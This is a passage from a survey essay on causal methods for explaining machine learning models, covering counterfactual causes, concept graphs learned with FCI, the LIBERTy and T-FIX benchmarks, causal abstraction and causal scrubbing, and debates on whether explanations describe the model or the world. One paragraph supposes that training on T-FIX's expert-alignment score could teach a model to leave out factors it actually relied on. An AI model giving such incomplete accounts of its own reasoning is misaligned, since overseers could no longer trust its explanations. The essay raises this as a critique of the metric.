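The third condition removes Alex's suburb from the list, but it can also remove factors that matter. Suppose the bank requires an income of $70,000 and its model secretly adds $5,000 to the income of applicants of another race. Alex earns $60,000. Changing only his race would raise his counted income to $65,000, which is still too low. Changing his race and adding $5,000 to his income would get him approved, but adding $10,000 alone would too, so income is the only cause that meets all three conditions. Yet Alex's race doubles the raise he needs, from $5,000 to $10,000. The list would reveal this only if it also showed how much the required raise depends on race.

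The second condition matters when another cause would have produced the same effect. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits the bottle first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the simple test. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw counts as a cause.

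An ordinary counterfactual test can miss discrimination, as a case described by Beckers shows. One manager rejects all religious applicants, another rejects all non-religious ones, and a single rejection excludes a candidate. A religious applicant would also have been rejected if they were not religious, so the test finds no discrimination. But the second manager did not reject this applicant. If we hold that decision fixed, the applicant would not have been rejected without being religious, so their religion caused the rejection.

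Beckers defines an actual cause differently. A fact is a cause if it guarantees the outcome and another value would not have guaranteed it at least as well. In the loan example, an applicant with an income of $250,000 and a background term of 50,000 has savings of $125,000. The bank would approve this person even with no income, because 5 × 50,000 exceeds 225,000, so income is not a cause on its own by Halpern and Pearl's definition. But an income of $250,000 guarantees approval even without savings, while $200,000 doesn't. Beckers concludes that earning $250,000 rather than $200,000 is an actual cause of the approval. Knowing this would help an applicant who is thinking of taking a lower-paid job and spending the savings.

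Chockler and Halpern also consider why a model did *not* find something, such as a tumour in a brain scan. In their account, an explanation is a set of pixels that would lead to the same output in nearly all the images under consideration, and that includes part of an actual cause. A small patch may be enough to explain "tumour", but no small patch can rule one out, because a tumour can appear anywhere in the brain. They report that existing tools can't explain such absences, because the tools start by ranking pixels by importance, and in these cases no pixel matters more than the rest.

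Explaining a "no tumour" answer is also difficult because brain tumours are rare. In a typical population, almost any pixel would seem enough to guarantee that answer. Chockler and Halpern propose judging explanations against scans of patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and requiring the explanations to hold with a probability very close to 1. Medical knowledge can also shorten the explanation. If doctors know how small a tumour can be, the program could show a net of pixels that cannot belong to a tumour, with gaps too small to contain one. Chockler and Halpern did not build or test such a program.

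### Turning a causal graph into a sentence

Most users would rather read a sentence than a list of causes. *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models* (Zečević, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) introduces Structural Causal Explanations, a method that generates a one-sentence explanation from a graph and a particular case. In its example, a doctor asks why the mobility of Hans, a 93-year-old patient, is "bad", meaning below average. His mobility is 26.2, and the average is 35.6.

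The program starts at mobility and follows the arrows backwards to its causes, then to their causes. For each arrow, it checks whether the effect is positive or negative, and whether Hans is above or below average on both variables. It writes "because of" if the cause pushes in the direction of Hans's actual result, and "although" if it pushes the other way. If a variable has several causes, the program uses "mostly" to mark the one with the strongest effect.

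| Arrow | Direction of effect | Hans's values | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health to mobility | Positive | Both low | because of |
| Age to health | Negative | Age high, health low | mostly because of |
| Food habits to health | Positive | Food habits good, health low | although |

The result is that Hans moves badly because of his poor health, which is mostly due to his age, although he eats well. The table follows the paper's worked example rather than its formal rules, which contain a mistake that would swap the wording for age and food habits.

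The word "mostly" in an explanation reflects the general strength of an arrow in the graph, so a patient who is slightly older than average and eats terribly would still read that age was the main reason. The program also doesn't calculate a counterfactual for the patient. If Hans had just broken his leg and the graph had no variable for injuries, the explanation would still give his health and age as the reasons. Zečević and colleagues leave hidden common causes to future work.

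A doctor can disagree with the sentence, which is an advantage. Zečević and colleagues envisage a process in which the doctor tells a developer which causal claim is wrong, for example that good food harms health. The developer then corrects the training, and the program produces a new graph and sentence. The researchers did not try this process with doctors, but they ran four smaller studies.

They first compared their method with CXPlain, which scores each input by how much a model's error grows without it. For Hans, CXPlain ranked age first, food habits second and health last. The scores didn't show that age reduces mobility while good food improves it, or that both act through health. This criticism is fair if the scores are read as causal explanations of Hans's condition, but CXPlain was designed to explain a model's predictions.

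The second study produced the best evidence for the method. Zečević and colleagues used NOTEARS, a program that learns causal graphs from data, on four datasets and turned the graphs into sentences. Two of the datasets gave the expected explanations. For Hans, the sentence attributed his bad health mainly to his good food habits. NOTEARS had wrongly assumed that the relations in these data were linear, and the absurd sentence made the error obvious, but a wrong arrow that produced a plausible sentence would be much harder to notice.

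In the third study, Zečević and colleagues added a penalty to NOTEARS for graphs that contradicted known explanations. They used artificial causal models and gave NOTEARS only ten data samples for each. The penalty removed many false arrows in the example they show, the one that improved most, and they say more experiments are needed. A program generated the known explanations, so the study doesn't show that experts could supply useful ones.

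Finally, 22 people judged which variables cause which in four everyday examples. Their answers formed a few clusters, and sentences based on their graphs were closer to the expected explanations than those based on learned graphs. But the participants saw only the variables' names, while the programs that learned graphs had only the data. Some participants also drew loops, which the method can't represent. For example, treatment speeds up recovery, which then reduces the need for treatment. The survey didn't ask whether sentences like the one about Hans helped anyone understand his condition.

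## Can the model's own behaviour be put into an expert's causal terms?

The graph used for the sentence about Hans describes a patient, but a causal graph can also describe a model. Its variables are then the model's output and concepts that an expert understands, such as fluid around the lungs. Such a graph is most useful when the model's real inputs mean little to the expert. A network that reads X-rays receives thousands of pixels, and a radiologist can't tell from a list of important pixels whether the network responded to fluid, a collapsed lung or a mark left by the scanner.

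### Learning the arrows from the outputs

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, propose a method that needs only labelled images and the model's predictions:

1. Experts choose concepts they can interpret, and someone labels every image with them.
2. The analyst runs the model on the images and records its predictions.
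3. An algorithm called FCI draws a graph of the concepts and the prediction. It works like the PC algorithm in Causal SHAP, but it also allows for hidden causes. The analyst tells it only that a prediction can't affect what is in the image.
4. The analyst reads off the links that end at the prediction.

| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| concept → prediction | The concept is a cause of the prediction |
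| concept ↔ prediction | A hidden cause affects both, and the concept is not a cause |
| concept ○→ prediction | The concept is a cause, or a hidden cause affects both, or both are true |
| no link | The two are independent once certain other concepts are known |

They first tried this on 5,000 artificial images of bars, circles and rectangles, with an imaginary person who responds to some of them. The person responds to 38% of images with neither a vertical bar nor a circle, 78% with only a circle, 88% with only a vertical bar, and 98% with both. Rectangles don't affect the response, but they are more common in images with circles. A network trained on the images predicted the response correctly 81% of the time, about the best possible because the response is partly random.

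Sani and colleagues then left circles off the list of concepts, as an expert might by mistake. FCI still identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction. It also drew a two-headed arrow between rectangles and the prediction, which correctly indicated that something was missing from the list.

FCI could detect this because horizontal bars also make rectangles more common. Once we know whether an image has a vertical bar, a horizontal bar gives no further information about the prediction. But it does among images with a rectangle, because if no horizontal bar accounts for the rectangle, a circle is more likely, and so is a positive prediction. This pattern shows that the rectangle and the prediction share a cause, and that the rectangle does not cause the prediction.

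The next test used 3,538 bird photographs, which a network sorted into nine groups with 87% accuracy. FCI was run on 26 attributes, using 50 random resamples of the data. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape appeared most consistently as causes or possible causes. SHAP and LIME could only highlight regions of the bird, so they couldn't separate the shape of a wing from its pattern.

Sani and colleagues also analysed a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with about 75% accuracy. Of seven findings, the most stable possible causes of its predictions were effusion (fluid around the lung), infiltration, and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). They found this reassuring because all three are relevant to pneumonia. However, the 119 comparison images came from patients with no reported findings, so any finding common among the pneumonia patients would be associated with the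 prediction even if the network relied on something else.

The method never changes an image, so an auditor can use it on commercial software with only the predictions, but the arrows are less certain as a result. Sani and colleagues mention a stronger test from dermatology, in which researchers gave a commercial program the same skin images with and without violet markings. The markings changed how likely the program was to classify a lesion as cancerous.

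### Hypotheses from a crowd

Experts can also miss features a model uses because they don't expect them. Biswas, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *CHIME*, therefore collected hypotheses from crowd workers. Workers saw a heatmap of the parts of an image that mattered most to the model's prediction, and named the objects there with their colours and shapes. The researchers then built a causal graph for each class of image. In one version, an object could affect the prediction directly or through its colour and shape. They used linear regression to estimate each concept's effect, so they could answer contrastive questions such as whether the model would still predict "kitchen" without the chair.

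To test the method, they trained two networks on photographs with deliberate biases. Most tea spoons lay on a yellow background, fish slices on green, and dinner cutlery on black. Fifty-eight workers supplied 565 annotations across this set of images and a second one.

For one network, the five strongest concepts for dinner cutlery correctly included black. Those for tea spoons included yellow, but green ranked higher. Those for fish slices left out green and included blue, which the researchers had added only as noise.

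Biswas and colleagues also searched the web for new images that showed each class's strongest concepts, and checked whether the networks assigned them to that class. The networks ranked that class first for 34% to 41% of the images, and first or second for 68% to 74%. With three classes, guessing would give 33% and 67%, so the concepts barely helped to predict what the networks would do. Possible reasons are that only one worker annotated each image, a linear model may be too simple, and the "interventions" took place only inside the regression, without changing any photographs.

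### Changing one concept in a text

Concepts are easier to change in text. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses this to benchmark explanations of language models. It has three artificial datasets, in which a model diagnoses an illness from a forum post, rates a job applicant from a personal statement, or predicts from an interview whether a nurse will experience violence at work.

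Each dataset starts from a structural causal model. In the hiring data, for example, gender affects education and work experience, which affect the applicant's quality. A program draws a value for each concept. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then writes a text to match those values, given a fictional author's background and a template for the text's structure.

To create a counterfactual, the program changes one concept, keeps the chance terms, and recalculates the concepts that depend on it. GPT-4o then writes the text again with the same background and template. The concept's effect on a model f is

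effect = f(rewritten text) − f(original text)

Toker and colleagues tested explanation methods against these effects for five language models. They measured each method's error, where 0 is perfect, and how often it ordered the effects of two changes correctly, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
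| Matching by predicted concepts (two versions) | 0.44–0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general similarity (two versions) | 0.49–0.51 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept inside the model (illness data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching means finding an existing text that is similar to the original but has the other value of the concept, and comparing the model's predictions for the two. The best version measures similarity using the internal activations of a network trained to predict the outcome. It worked much better for DeBERTa, a small model trained on the same task (0.16 and 0.88), than for GPT-4o, which was not (0.48 and 0.70).

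On an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews, counterfactuals written by language models had beaten matching. People wrote that benchmark's reference texts by changing the originals as little as possible, much as language models do. In *LIBERTy*, however, changing one concept can alter several others. Which method ranks higher therefore depends partly on which counterfactual the user wants. An applicant who asks how the model's output would change if only the name on their statement were different needs the minimal edit.

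The benchmark can also measure how strongly a model responds to each concept. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o was relatively insensitive to race, gender and age, probably because of its safety training. This was true in the hiring data, but in the workplace violence data GPT-4o responded to race more strongly than any other model they tested, and more strongly than the true effect warranted.

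### A graph of a language model's reasoning

A benchmark needs someone to supply the concepts. In the method that Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, published in June, the language model proposes them itself. The method has four phases:

1. The model classifies a set of texts. Its answers replace the correct labels, since the goal is to explain the model.
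2. It proposes concepts that distinguish its answers, and records which answers each concept supports in each text. A headache, for example, may support both migraine and sinusitis.
3. It rewrites each text many times in a chain, changing one concept at a time. For instance, it might remove the words "gets worse in the light" from a description of a headache to weaken the evidence for migraine. The program accepts a rewrite only if the intended concept changes and at most one or two others do. It allows up to five further attempts.
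4. A causal discovery algorithm draws a graph from the resulting data. The algorithm allows loops, in case the concepts influence one another.

The chains add combinations of concepts that are rare in ordinary texts, which makes the concepts' effects easier to separate. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tried the method on three models. Nobody knows the true graph, so they tested whether a prediction's direct causes in the graph, its "parents", predicted the model's answer better than other sets of concepts did. The table gives the range across the models.

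| Task | Parents in the graph | Other sets, on average | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing an illness | 63–67% | 56–61% | 33% |
| Rating film reviews | 80–84% | 75–78% | 50% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 64–83% | 62–78% | 50% |

The set of parents predicted best every time, but the comparison was easy because the other sets always lacked at least one parent, and many contained only one or two concepts. The test also measures prediction, not causation. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues did not compare their method with any other explanation method.

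For the illness data, all three models proposed fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and sensitivity to light, which match symptoms the benchmark's designers had used to generate the texts. For film reviews, the models proposed different concepts, such as "sincerity" for one and "audience appeal" for another. With more rewriting, the graphs for two of the models stopped changing, while the third model's graph kept changing slightly.

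A more serious concern is that the same model proposes the concepts, labels the texts, rewrites them and checks the rewrites. If it misidentifies what a text contains, the error can affect every later phase. The researchers suggest human audits or checks by other models.

### Swapping parts of the network

Someone with access to a network's internal values can test a causal hypothesis about it directly. The usual approach is causal abstraction, which compares the network with a simpler causal model expressed in human terms. The simpler model is acceptable if swapping the value of one of its variables has the same effect as swapping the values in the matching part of the network.

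A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the numbers are warning points for a patient's pulse, breathing and temperature. The hypothesis is that the network first adds pulse and breathing, stores this subtotal in one neuron, and then adds temperature. Ann's points are 1, 3 and 5, so her subtotal is 4 and her total is 9. Ben's are 4, 5 and 6, so his subtotal is 9 and his total is 15. If the hypothesis is right, replacing Ann's subtotal with Ben's should change her total to 9 + 5 = 14.

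The researcher now runs the network on Ann's points, replaces the neuron's value with the one it had for Ben, and reads the output. Other hypotheses about the neuron predict different results:

| What the neuron stores | Ann's total after the swap |
|---|---|
| Pulse + breathing | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| Breathing + temperature | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| Breathing only | 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

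A result of 14 supports the hypothesis, and the researcher repeats the test with many pairs of patients. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the prediction. A network can perform its task perfectly and still score below 100%, which means it reaches its answers differently from the human model.

It is hard to know which part of the network to swap, because large networks have an enormous number of candidates and a concept may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore often transform a layer's values with a reversible function, called an alignment map, swap part of the result, and then reverse the transformation. The map is usually linear.

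Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test can become meaningless, because under fairly weak assumptions a sufficiently flexible map can make any network match any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored 100% on a task that requires picking out the right name in a sentence. Linear maps avoid this problem, but there is strong evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, so a linear test may miss a concept that the network uses.

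### Swaps that should make no difference

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* presents a related test, based on swaps that should leave the network's performance unchanged if a hypothesis about how it works is correct. Suppose a network raises an alarm if either of a patient's first two readings is above 3, and the hypothesis is that part A of the network checks the first reading. For a patient with readings of 5, 6 and 7, the program can replace A's activation with A's activation for a patient with 8, 0 and 4, because 5 and 8 are both above 3. It can also replace anything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, such as the third reading. The program makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, choosing the replacements at random. If the average error rises substantially, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

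If the error stays the same, the hypothesis may still be false. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a program that adds up a list of numbers but always gives a result 2 too high. The last number is randomly 1 or −1, and a false hypothesis states that the program ignores it. Scrubbing therefore replaces the last number at random:

- In half of all cases the replacement is the same number, and the error stays at 2.
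- In a quarter of cases, −1 replaces 1. The result falls by 2, and the error is 0.
- In a quarter of cases, 1 replaces −1. The result rises by 2, and the error is 4.

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis passes. Checking each input separately would reveal the problem, because the error would vary among 0, 2 and 4. Such cancellation is more likely when a model performs badly, since random swaps can then improve some of its answers. Scrubbing also can't distinguish two methods that always give the same result, such as two ways of sorting a list, if the hypothesis treats the whole calculation as a single step.

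### When the network uses other concepts

The main limit of all these methods is that a network may not use the expert's concepts. Mechanist philosophers accept this possibility, but a program that learns a graph from a fixed list of concepts will produce a graph even if the network doesn't use them. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues even require every effect of the text on the prediction to pass through the listed concepts. If a model based its diagnoses partly on something unlisted, such as patients' spelling, the graph could not show it.

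Suppose a pneumonia network relies on the type of scanner, because the hospital uses a portable one for its sickest patients, but a radiologist has listed only medical findings as concepts. FCI might draw a two-headed arrow between effusion and the prediction, since severe illness makes both effusion and the portable scanner more likely. The arrow is a sign that a concept is missing, but it appears only if the missing concept is related to a listed one. If the hospital assigned scanners at random, the graph would contain no such arrow, and the network's predictions would only seem harder to explain.

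A more direct check is to compare X-rays that have the same value for every listed concept. If the network gives them different scores, either it is using something else or a concept is too coarse. For example, "effusion" may cover both a trace of fluid and a lung surrounded by it. This check would be worth making on Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues' graphs, where the parents failed to predict about a third of the diagnoses. Those failures might come from missing concepts, labelling errors or the simple regression they used.

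The analyst can also edit the image. If adding a realistic effusion never changes the score, the network doesn't use effusion, however strongly effusion and the score are associated. Sani and colleagues suggest using generative models to make such images. The edit must not introduce other changes that the network might respond to. For tests inside the network, a useful control based on Sutter and colleagues' experiment is to fit the same kind of alignment map to an untrained copy. If the copy matches the expert's model equally well, the trained network's match is no evidence that it learned the concept.

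When these checks find a mismatch, the analyst can show the radiologist pairs of X-rays with the same findings but very different scores. The radiologist may notice that the high scores come from the portable scanner, and the analyst can then add the scanner type to the list and run the analysis again. If nobody can say what the high-scoring images have in common, the graph should include an arrow from an unnamed variable.

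## When does the explanation describe the model, the world or only the expert's beliefs?

If an analyst builds an explanation to agree with an expert, it will look right to that expert even when the model works differently. The agreement comes from how the analyst built the explanation, so it is not evidence about the model.

The pneumonia network that reads the type of scanner shows how this happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives a score of 80% to every image from the portable scanner and 20% to every image from the fixed one, and ignores everything else. Half the patients have an effusion. The hospital uses the portable scanner for 80% of them and for 20% of the other patients. An analyst who may use only the radiologist's variables compares the average scores:

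- With an effusion: 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68%
- Without an effusion: 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 32%

The resulting explanation is that an effusion raises the score by 36 points. A radiologist would find this sensible, but adding an effusion to an image would not change the score.

This explanation accounts for only 36% of the variation in the scores, which might make a careful analyst suspicious. But if the hospital used the portable scanner for 95% of patients with an effusion and 5% of the others, the apparent effect would grow to 54 points and account for 81% of the variation. The false explanation fits better the more closely the expert's variable follows the one the network uses. The few patients who break the pattern would show that the explanation is wrong. For example, it predicts a score of 77% for a patient with an effusion and an image from the fixed scanner, but the network gives 20%.

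*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses a study in which DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using positive and negative images from different sources. Heatmaps highlighted the edges of the images and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. Swapping such a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. An explanation limited to findings in the lungs would have hidden the networks' reliance on these markers.

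### Adding expert knowledge to the search

Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, turn the preference for familiar terms into part of a formula. In one version, a program looks for the explanation e that minimises

penalty(e) + λ × incompatibility(e, E)

The penalty measures how poor the explanation is by ordinary standards. The incompatibility measures how far the explanation departs from the expert's knowledge E, and λ sets the weight given to this incompatibility.

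For a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the original, the penalty measures how unfaithful it is, and the incompatibility can be the number of features it uses that are not on the expert's list. In the pneumonia example, the penalty is the share of variation in the network's output that the surrogate fails to explain. The total is 0.64 for a surrogate based on effusion and λ for one based on the scanner, which explains all the variation but is not on the list. The search therefore chooses effusion, the false explanation, whenever λ is above 0.64, or above 0.19 in the hospital where scanner and effusion nearly always go together.

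Jeyasothy and colleagues did not measure this trade-off with faithfulness. They tested counterfactual explanations, for which the penalty is the squared distance between the original case and the altered one. Their program, KICE, looks for an altered case that is close to the original but changes unfamiliar features as little as possible. No experts took part. The "known" features were those that appeared in a small decision tree trained on the same data. These are the averages for a breast cancer dataset:

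| Method | Squared distance | Part due to unfamiliar features |
|---|---|---|
| Closest counterfactual | 8.82 | 7.27 |
| KICE | 10.74 | 1.25 |
| Familiar features only | 22.42 | 0 |

KICE removed most of the change to unfamiliar features but increased the total change by about a fifth. Its counterfactuals are still true of the model, and the only thing the user doesn't learn is that a smaller change would have been enough.

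The averages exclude the 11% of cases in which the program found no counterfactual that changed only familiar features. These failures suggest that the model depends on something the expert has not listed. For the pneumonia network, every search restricted to medical findings would fail. A surrogate always produces an answer, so users get no such warning.

Jeyasothy and colleagues also describe a search with the opposite aim, which penalises features the expert already knows about. It would favour the scanner. They did not test it, but running both searches would be a simple check against circularity.

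### Where the expert's knowledge comes from

Interviewing experts is slow. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) mention a project that needed four weeks of interviews with 11 astronomers. For their own work, they had an AI research tool review the literature and draft a list of criteria for each task. Ten specialists in medicine, cosmology and psychology then deleted mistakes, added what was missing and revised the lists until they were satisfied. This saves time, but people who start from a draft may overlook what it leaves out.

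Algorithms that infer graphs from data are quicker, but their results often conflict. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Ensemble Agent* that different algorithms can return conflicting graphs from the same dataset, and that an algorithm that does well in one field may fail in another. Repeating a run doesn't show which arrows are right either. Buijsman describes in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* a method that researchers ran 100 times on the same data. It found one true arrow in 54 runs and reversed it in 35, and it included the same false arrow in 95.

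Hidden common causes add to the problem. Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues (2026) observe in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains* that the usual assumption of no hidden common causes rarely holds. They also looked for a study of real data whose graph passed all of its own independence tests, but found none.

Some researchers ask a language model instead of an expert. Li and colleagues warn that its answers may have little to do with the data, especially when the descriptions of the variables are vague or misleading. Their method uses the language model only to help decide borderline cases. Several algorithms analyse many resamples of the data, and the program records how often each one finds a given arrow. If three algorithms find it in 90%, 40% and 20% of the resamples, the average is 50%. When the average is close to the threshold for acceptance, the language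 model rates how far to trust each algorithm for that arrow. Ratings of 8, 1 and 1 would give a weighted average of 78%. The method did best overall on eight benchmarks, but the language model can't add an arrow that every algorithm missed.

Even a graph with the right arrows can lead to bad advice if the equations are wrong. The loan applicant's $10,000 raise was enough only because people saved 30% of any extra income. If they save 20%, the raise adds 10,000 + 5 × 2,000 = 20,000 to the bank's total, which is 5,000 too little. The applicant would then need a raise of $12,500. An adviser who knows only that the rate is between 20% and 40% would have to recommend $12,500 to be safe, although someone who saves 40% needs only about $8,300. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* addresses this kind of uncertainty.

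### Scoring agreement with experts

Havaldar and colleagues built T-FIX to measure expert alignment, which is agreement between the considerations an explanation stresses and those a specialist would use. They treat it as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. The benchmark scores the explanations that language models write for their own answers, in several steps:

1. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, splits the explanation into single claims. It removes those that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the answer.
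2. It groups the remaining claims by the expert criterion they relate to.
3. It judges whether each group matches its criterion completely (1), partially (0.5) or not at all (0).
4. Each claim receives the best score of any group it belongs to. Removed and unrelated claims receive 0, and the average over all the claims is the final score.

For instance, one criterion for sepsis is an age over 65. The claim that a patient is at risk because they are 72 matches this criterion completely, and so does the claim that a patient is not at risk because they are 37.

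Havaldar and colleagues tested six models on 100 cases for each of seven tasks. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores when the researchers asked the models only for an answer and an explanation.

| Task | Expert alignment |
|---|---|
| Estimating properties of the universe from maps of matter | 0.74–0.90 |
| Classifying supernovae and similar objects | 0.63–0.89 |
| Rating the politeness of a conversation | 0.83–0.89 |
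| Naming the emotion in a comment | 0.87–0.92 |
| Finding safe places to cut in gallbladder surgery | 0.54–0.76 |
| Predicting cardiac arrest | 0.32–0.68 |
| Predicting sepsis | 0.36–0.56 |

More elaborate prompts generally did not help. For most tasks, alignment had little or no correlation with the accuracy of the answers. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that the best current models do not appear to rely on expert reasoning. The benchmark can't establish this because it scores only the text. An expert's criteria might affect a model's answer but be described badly in its explanation, or appear in the explanation without affecting the answer.

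Under this formula, an explanation can also score higher by omitting true claims. An explanation of a sepsis prediction that makes three claims matching the criteria scores 1. If it adds that the model also relied on the patient's ward, which is true but matches none of the criteria, the score falls to 0.75. Havaldar and colleagues suggest that developers might train models to write more expert-aligned explanations. Training on this score alone could teach a model to leave out factors it relied on, such as the ward.

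### A record of rules

*Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes an engine that records the premises, rule, conclusion and reason for each step, so no one has to guess how a neural network reached its answer. The engine applies fixed rules to the results of an earlier program, which compares a patient's data with a knowledge graph, a structured store of medical facts, for dengue, malaria and influenza. For example, it recommends a dengue antigen test only if that evidence is missing and the written policy lists the test.

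The engine distinguishes a missing result from one that the program has only partly encoded and from one that does not support the disease. To test whether the distinction mattered, Das and colleagues treated all three as missing in 90 explanations, covering three diseases for each of 30 patients. The recommendations changed in 20 of them. In ten dengue cases, the engine had partly encoded signs of abnormally concentrated blood, a warning sign. When these counted as missing, advice to rest and drink fluids replaced the recommendation for urgent review.

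In an audit of records from 11,289 patients, every item of evidence could be traced to a source file, and all 203,202 numerical comparisons between the program's output and the explanations matched. A separate checker caught all 450 errors that the researchers had deliberately inserted. Das and colleagues state that none of this establishes clinical correctness. The two clinicians among them reviewed the recommendations, not the medical knowledge behind the disease scores. If a record wrongly showed that the laboratory had done a test, the engine could fail to recommend it, and its explanation would still look complete. A doctor can see from the trace which rules the engine applied, but not whether those rules, or the facts it applied them to, are right.

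### From the model to the world

A faithful explanation of an accurate model can still be wrong about the world. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that scientists can nevertheless learn about a phenomenon from a model whose workings they don't understand, provided that "link uncertainty" is low, meaning that good scientific evidence connects the model to the phenomenon. Dermatologists, for example, already have evidence that the look of a mole is related to cancer, which supports the link for a network that classifies moles. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) explains that Sullivan distinguishes how something could happen from how it actually happens. Showing how it actually happens requires more evidence about the link, rather than more knowledge of the network.

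Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that this holds only for a weak kind of understanding, such as knowing that certain things in a field are related. In their view, explaining why something happens requires knowing its actual mechanism, so not understanding the network limits what scientists can learn from it.

Oh and Jin argue that even a complete understanding of the network would not be enough. Reliability measures how well a model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches the model. Neither shows whether the model reaches its answers in the same way that the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

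The COVID-19 networks failed at new hospitals, so testing there could reveal the problem. Oh and Jin also consider a clue that works everywhere, such as the way staff position a patient for the X-ray. If sick patients lie differently from healthy ones in every hospital available for testing, a network that relies on positioning will make the same predictions as one that relies on the lungs, and validation cannot distinguish them. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the two networks, but the hospitals have no such patient. Researchers would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Both require knowledge about the disease or the hospital that does not come from the model.

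Suppose two models agree with the phenomenon on every possible input, but only one follows the same steps as nature. Both can have perfectly faithful explanations, but only that model's explanation describes nature. Oh and Jin accept that if developers build known causes into a model from the start, its explanation could describe the world, but only because the developers put that knowledge there. An expert who recognised their own graph in such an explanation would learn nothing new.

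This argument is convincing for mechanisms but weaker for causes. In Woodward's interventionist account, we could learn what causes what from a model that correctly predicted the result of every intervention, even if its calculations did not resemble the body's processes. But hospitals usually validate models on observational patient data, which does not test such predictions.

### Models built to find causes

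Buijsman argues that machine learning can provide causal explanations if researchers design it for that purpose. One method is double machine learning, which estimates the effect θ of a treatment when other variables X influence both the treatment and the outcome:

- outcome = θ × treatment + g(X) + chance
- treatment = m(X) + chance

One model predicts the treatment from X and another predicts the outcome from X. The researcher subtracts each prediction from the actual value and measures how the remainders are related, which gives θ. Cao and colleagues used this method to study chemicals that disperse oil spills. The chemicals increased the number and productivity of microbes, which broke down more of the oil. They helped in salty water but did harm in water with little salt. The researchers had to supply the causal graph first, so an error in it could have made the estimates wrong.

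Ordinary predictive models are less suitable. Buijsman's example is a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, which predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. The hospital sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved lives. Buijsman calls the level of care a confounder, but it is a step between asthma and survival, because asthma led to the better care. Asthma may therefore have lowered the risk of death in that hospital, but it would be wrong to conclude that asthma protects the lungs or that these patients need less care.

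Researchers can now extract small causal models from large networks. One such model, with at most two intermediate variables, matched the behaviour of the language model Alpaca in 85% of tests on a task about price ranges. Buijsman regards an extracted graph as only a candidate explanation of the world, because it inherits the network's faults. A graph extracted from the pneumonia model would still show asthma lowering the risk. One extracted from a climate model that violates the conservation of energy would violate it too.

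### Is there one true causal model?

In *Position*, Karimi argues that researchers disagree about explanations because they have ignored the right standard, the true structural causal model of the system. Karimi divides the field's questions into six types, covering the data, the model and individual decisions, and then states two theorems. The first is that the true causal model is enough to answer all six, and the second is that any different model gets at least one wrong.

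The theorems prove less than they seem to. Karimi defines a correct answer as one that matches the true causal model, so it is unsurprising that this model is sufficient. The proof of necessity assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions, which is almost the same as assuming the conclusion. Karimi replies that the true model is an ideal to approximate, like the best possible classifier in statistics. He concedes that hidden common causes and limited data usually prevent researchers from finding it, and that explanations based on correlation may be enough for spotting biases or anomalies. The proposal is still useful because it requires people to state whether they are explaining the network or the patient's body.

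Kungurtsev and colleagues doubt that a single formal definition of cause can serve every science. They see a causal explanation as a story about the mechanisms that matter most in a particular field. Physicists can often write equations that describe a whole system. This is harder in biology, because organisms constantly exchange matter and energy with their surroundings and their processes interact at many scales. Social scientists are even less likely to have a complete model. The less completely a field's models describe the mechanism, the more a causal claim needs consistent evidence from several kinds of research.

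Kungurtsev and colleagues still consider causal graphs powerful statistical tools, but think researchers overstate what the graphs prove. If a doctor draws an arrow from infection to low blood pressure in such a graph, the arrow stands for events in cells, blood vessels and the heart. One hospital's data can support that arrow, but much of the reason to believe it comes from laboratory work and trials. Karimi could accept this and treat such evidence as the way to approach the true model.

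### Explanations as sources of hypotheses

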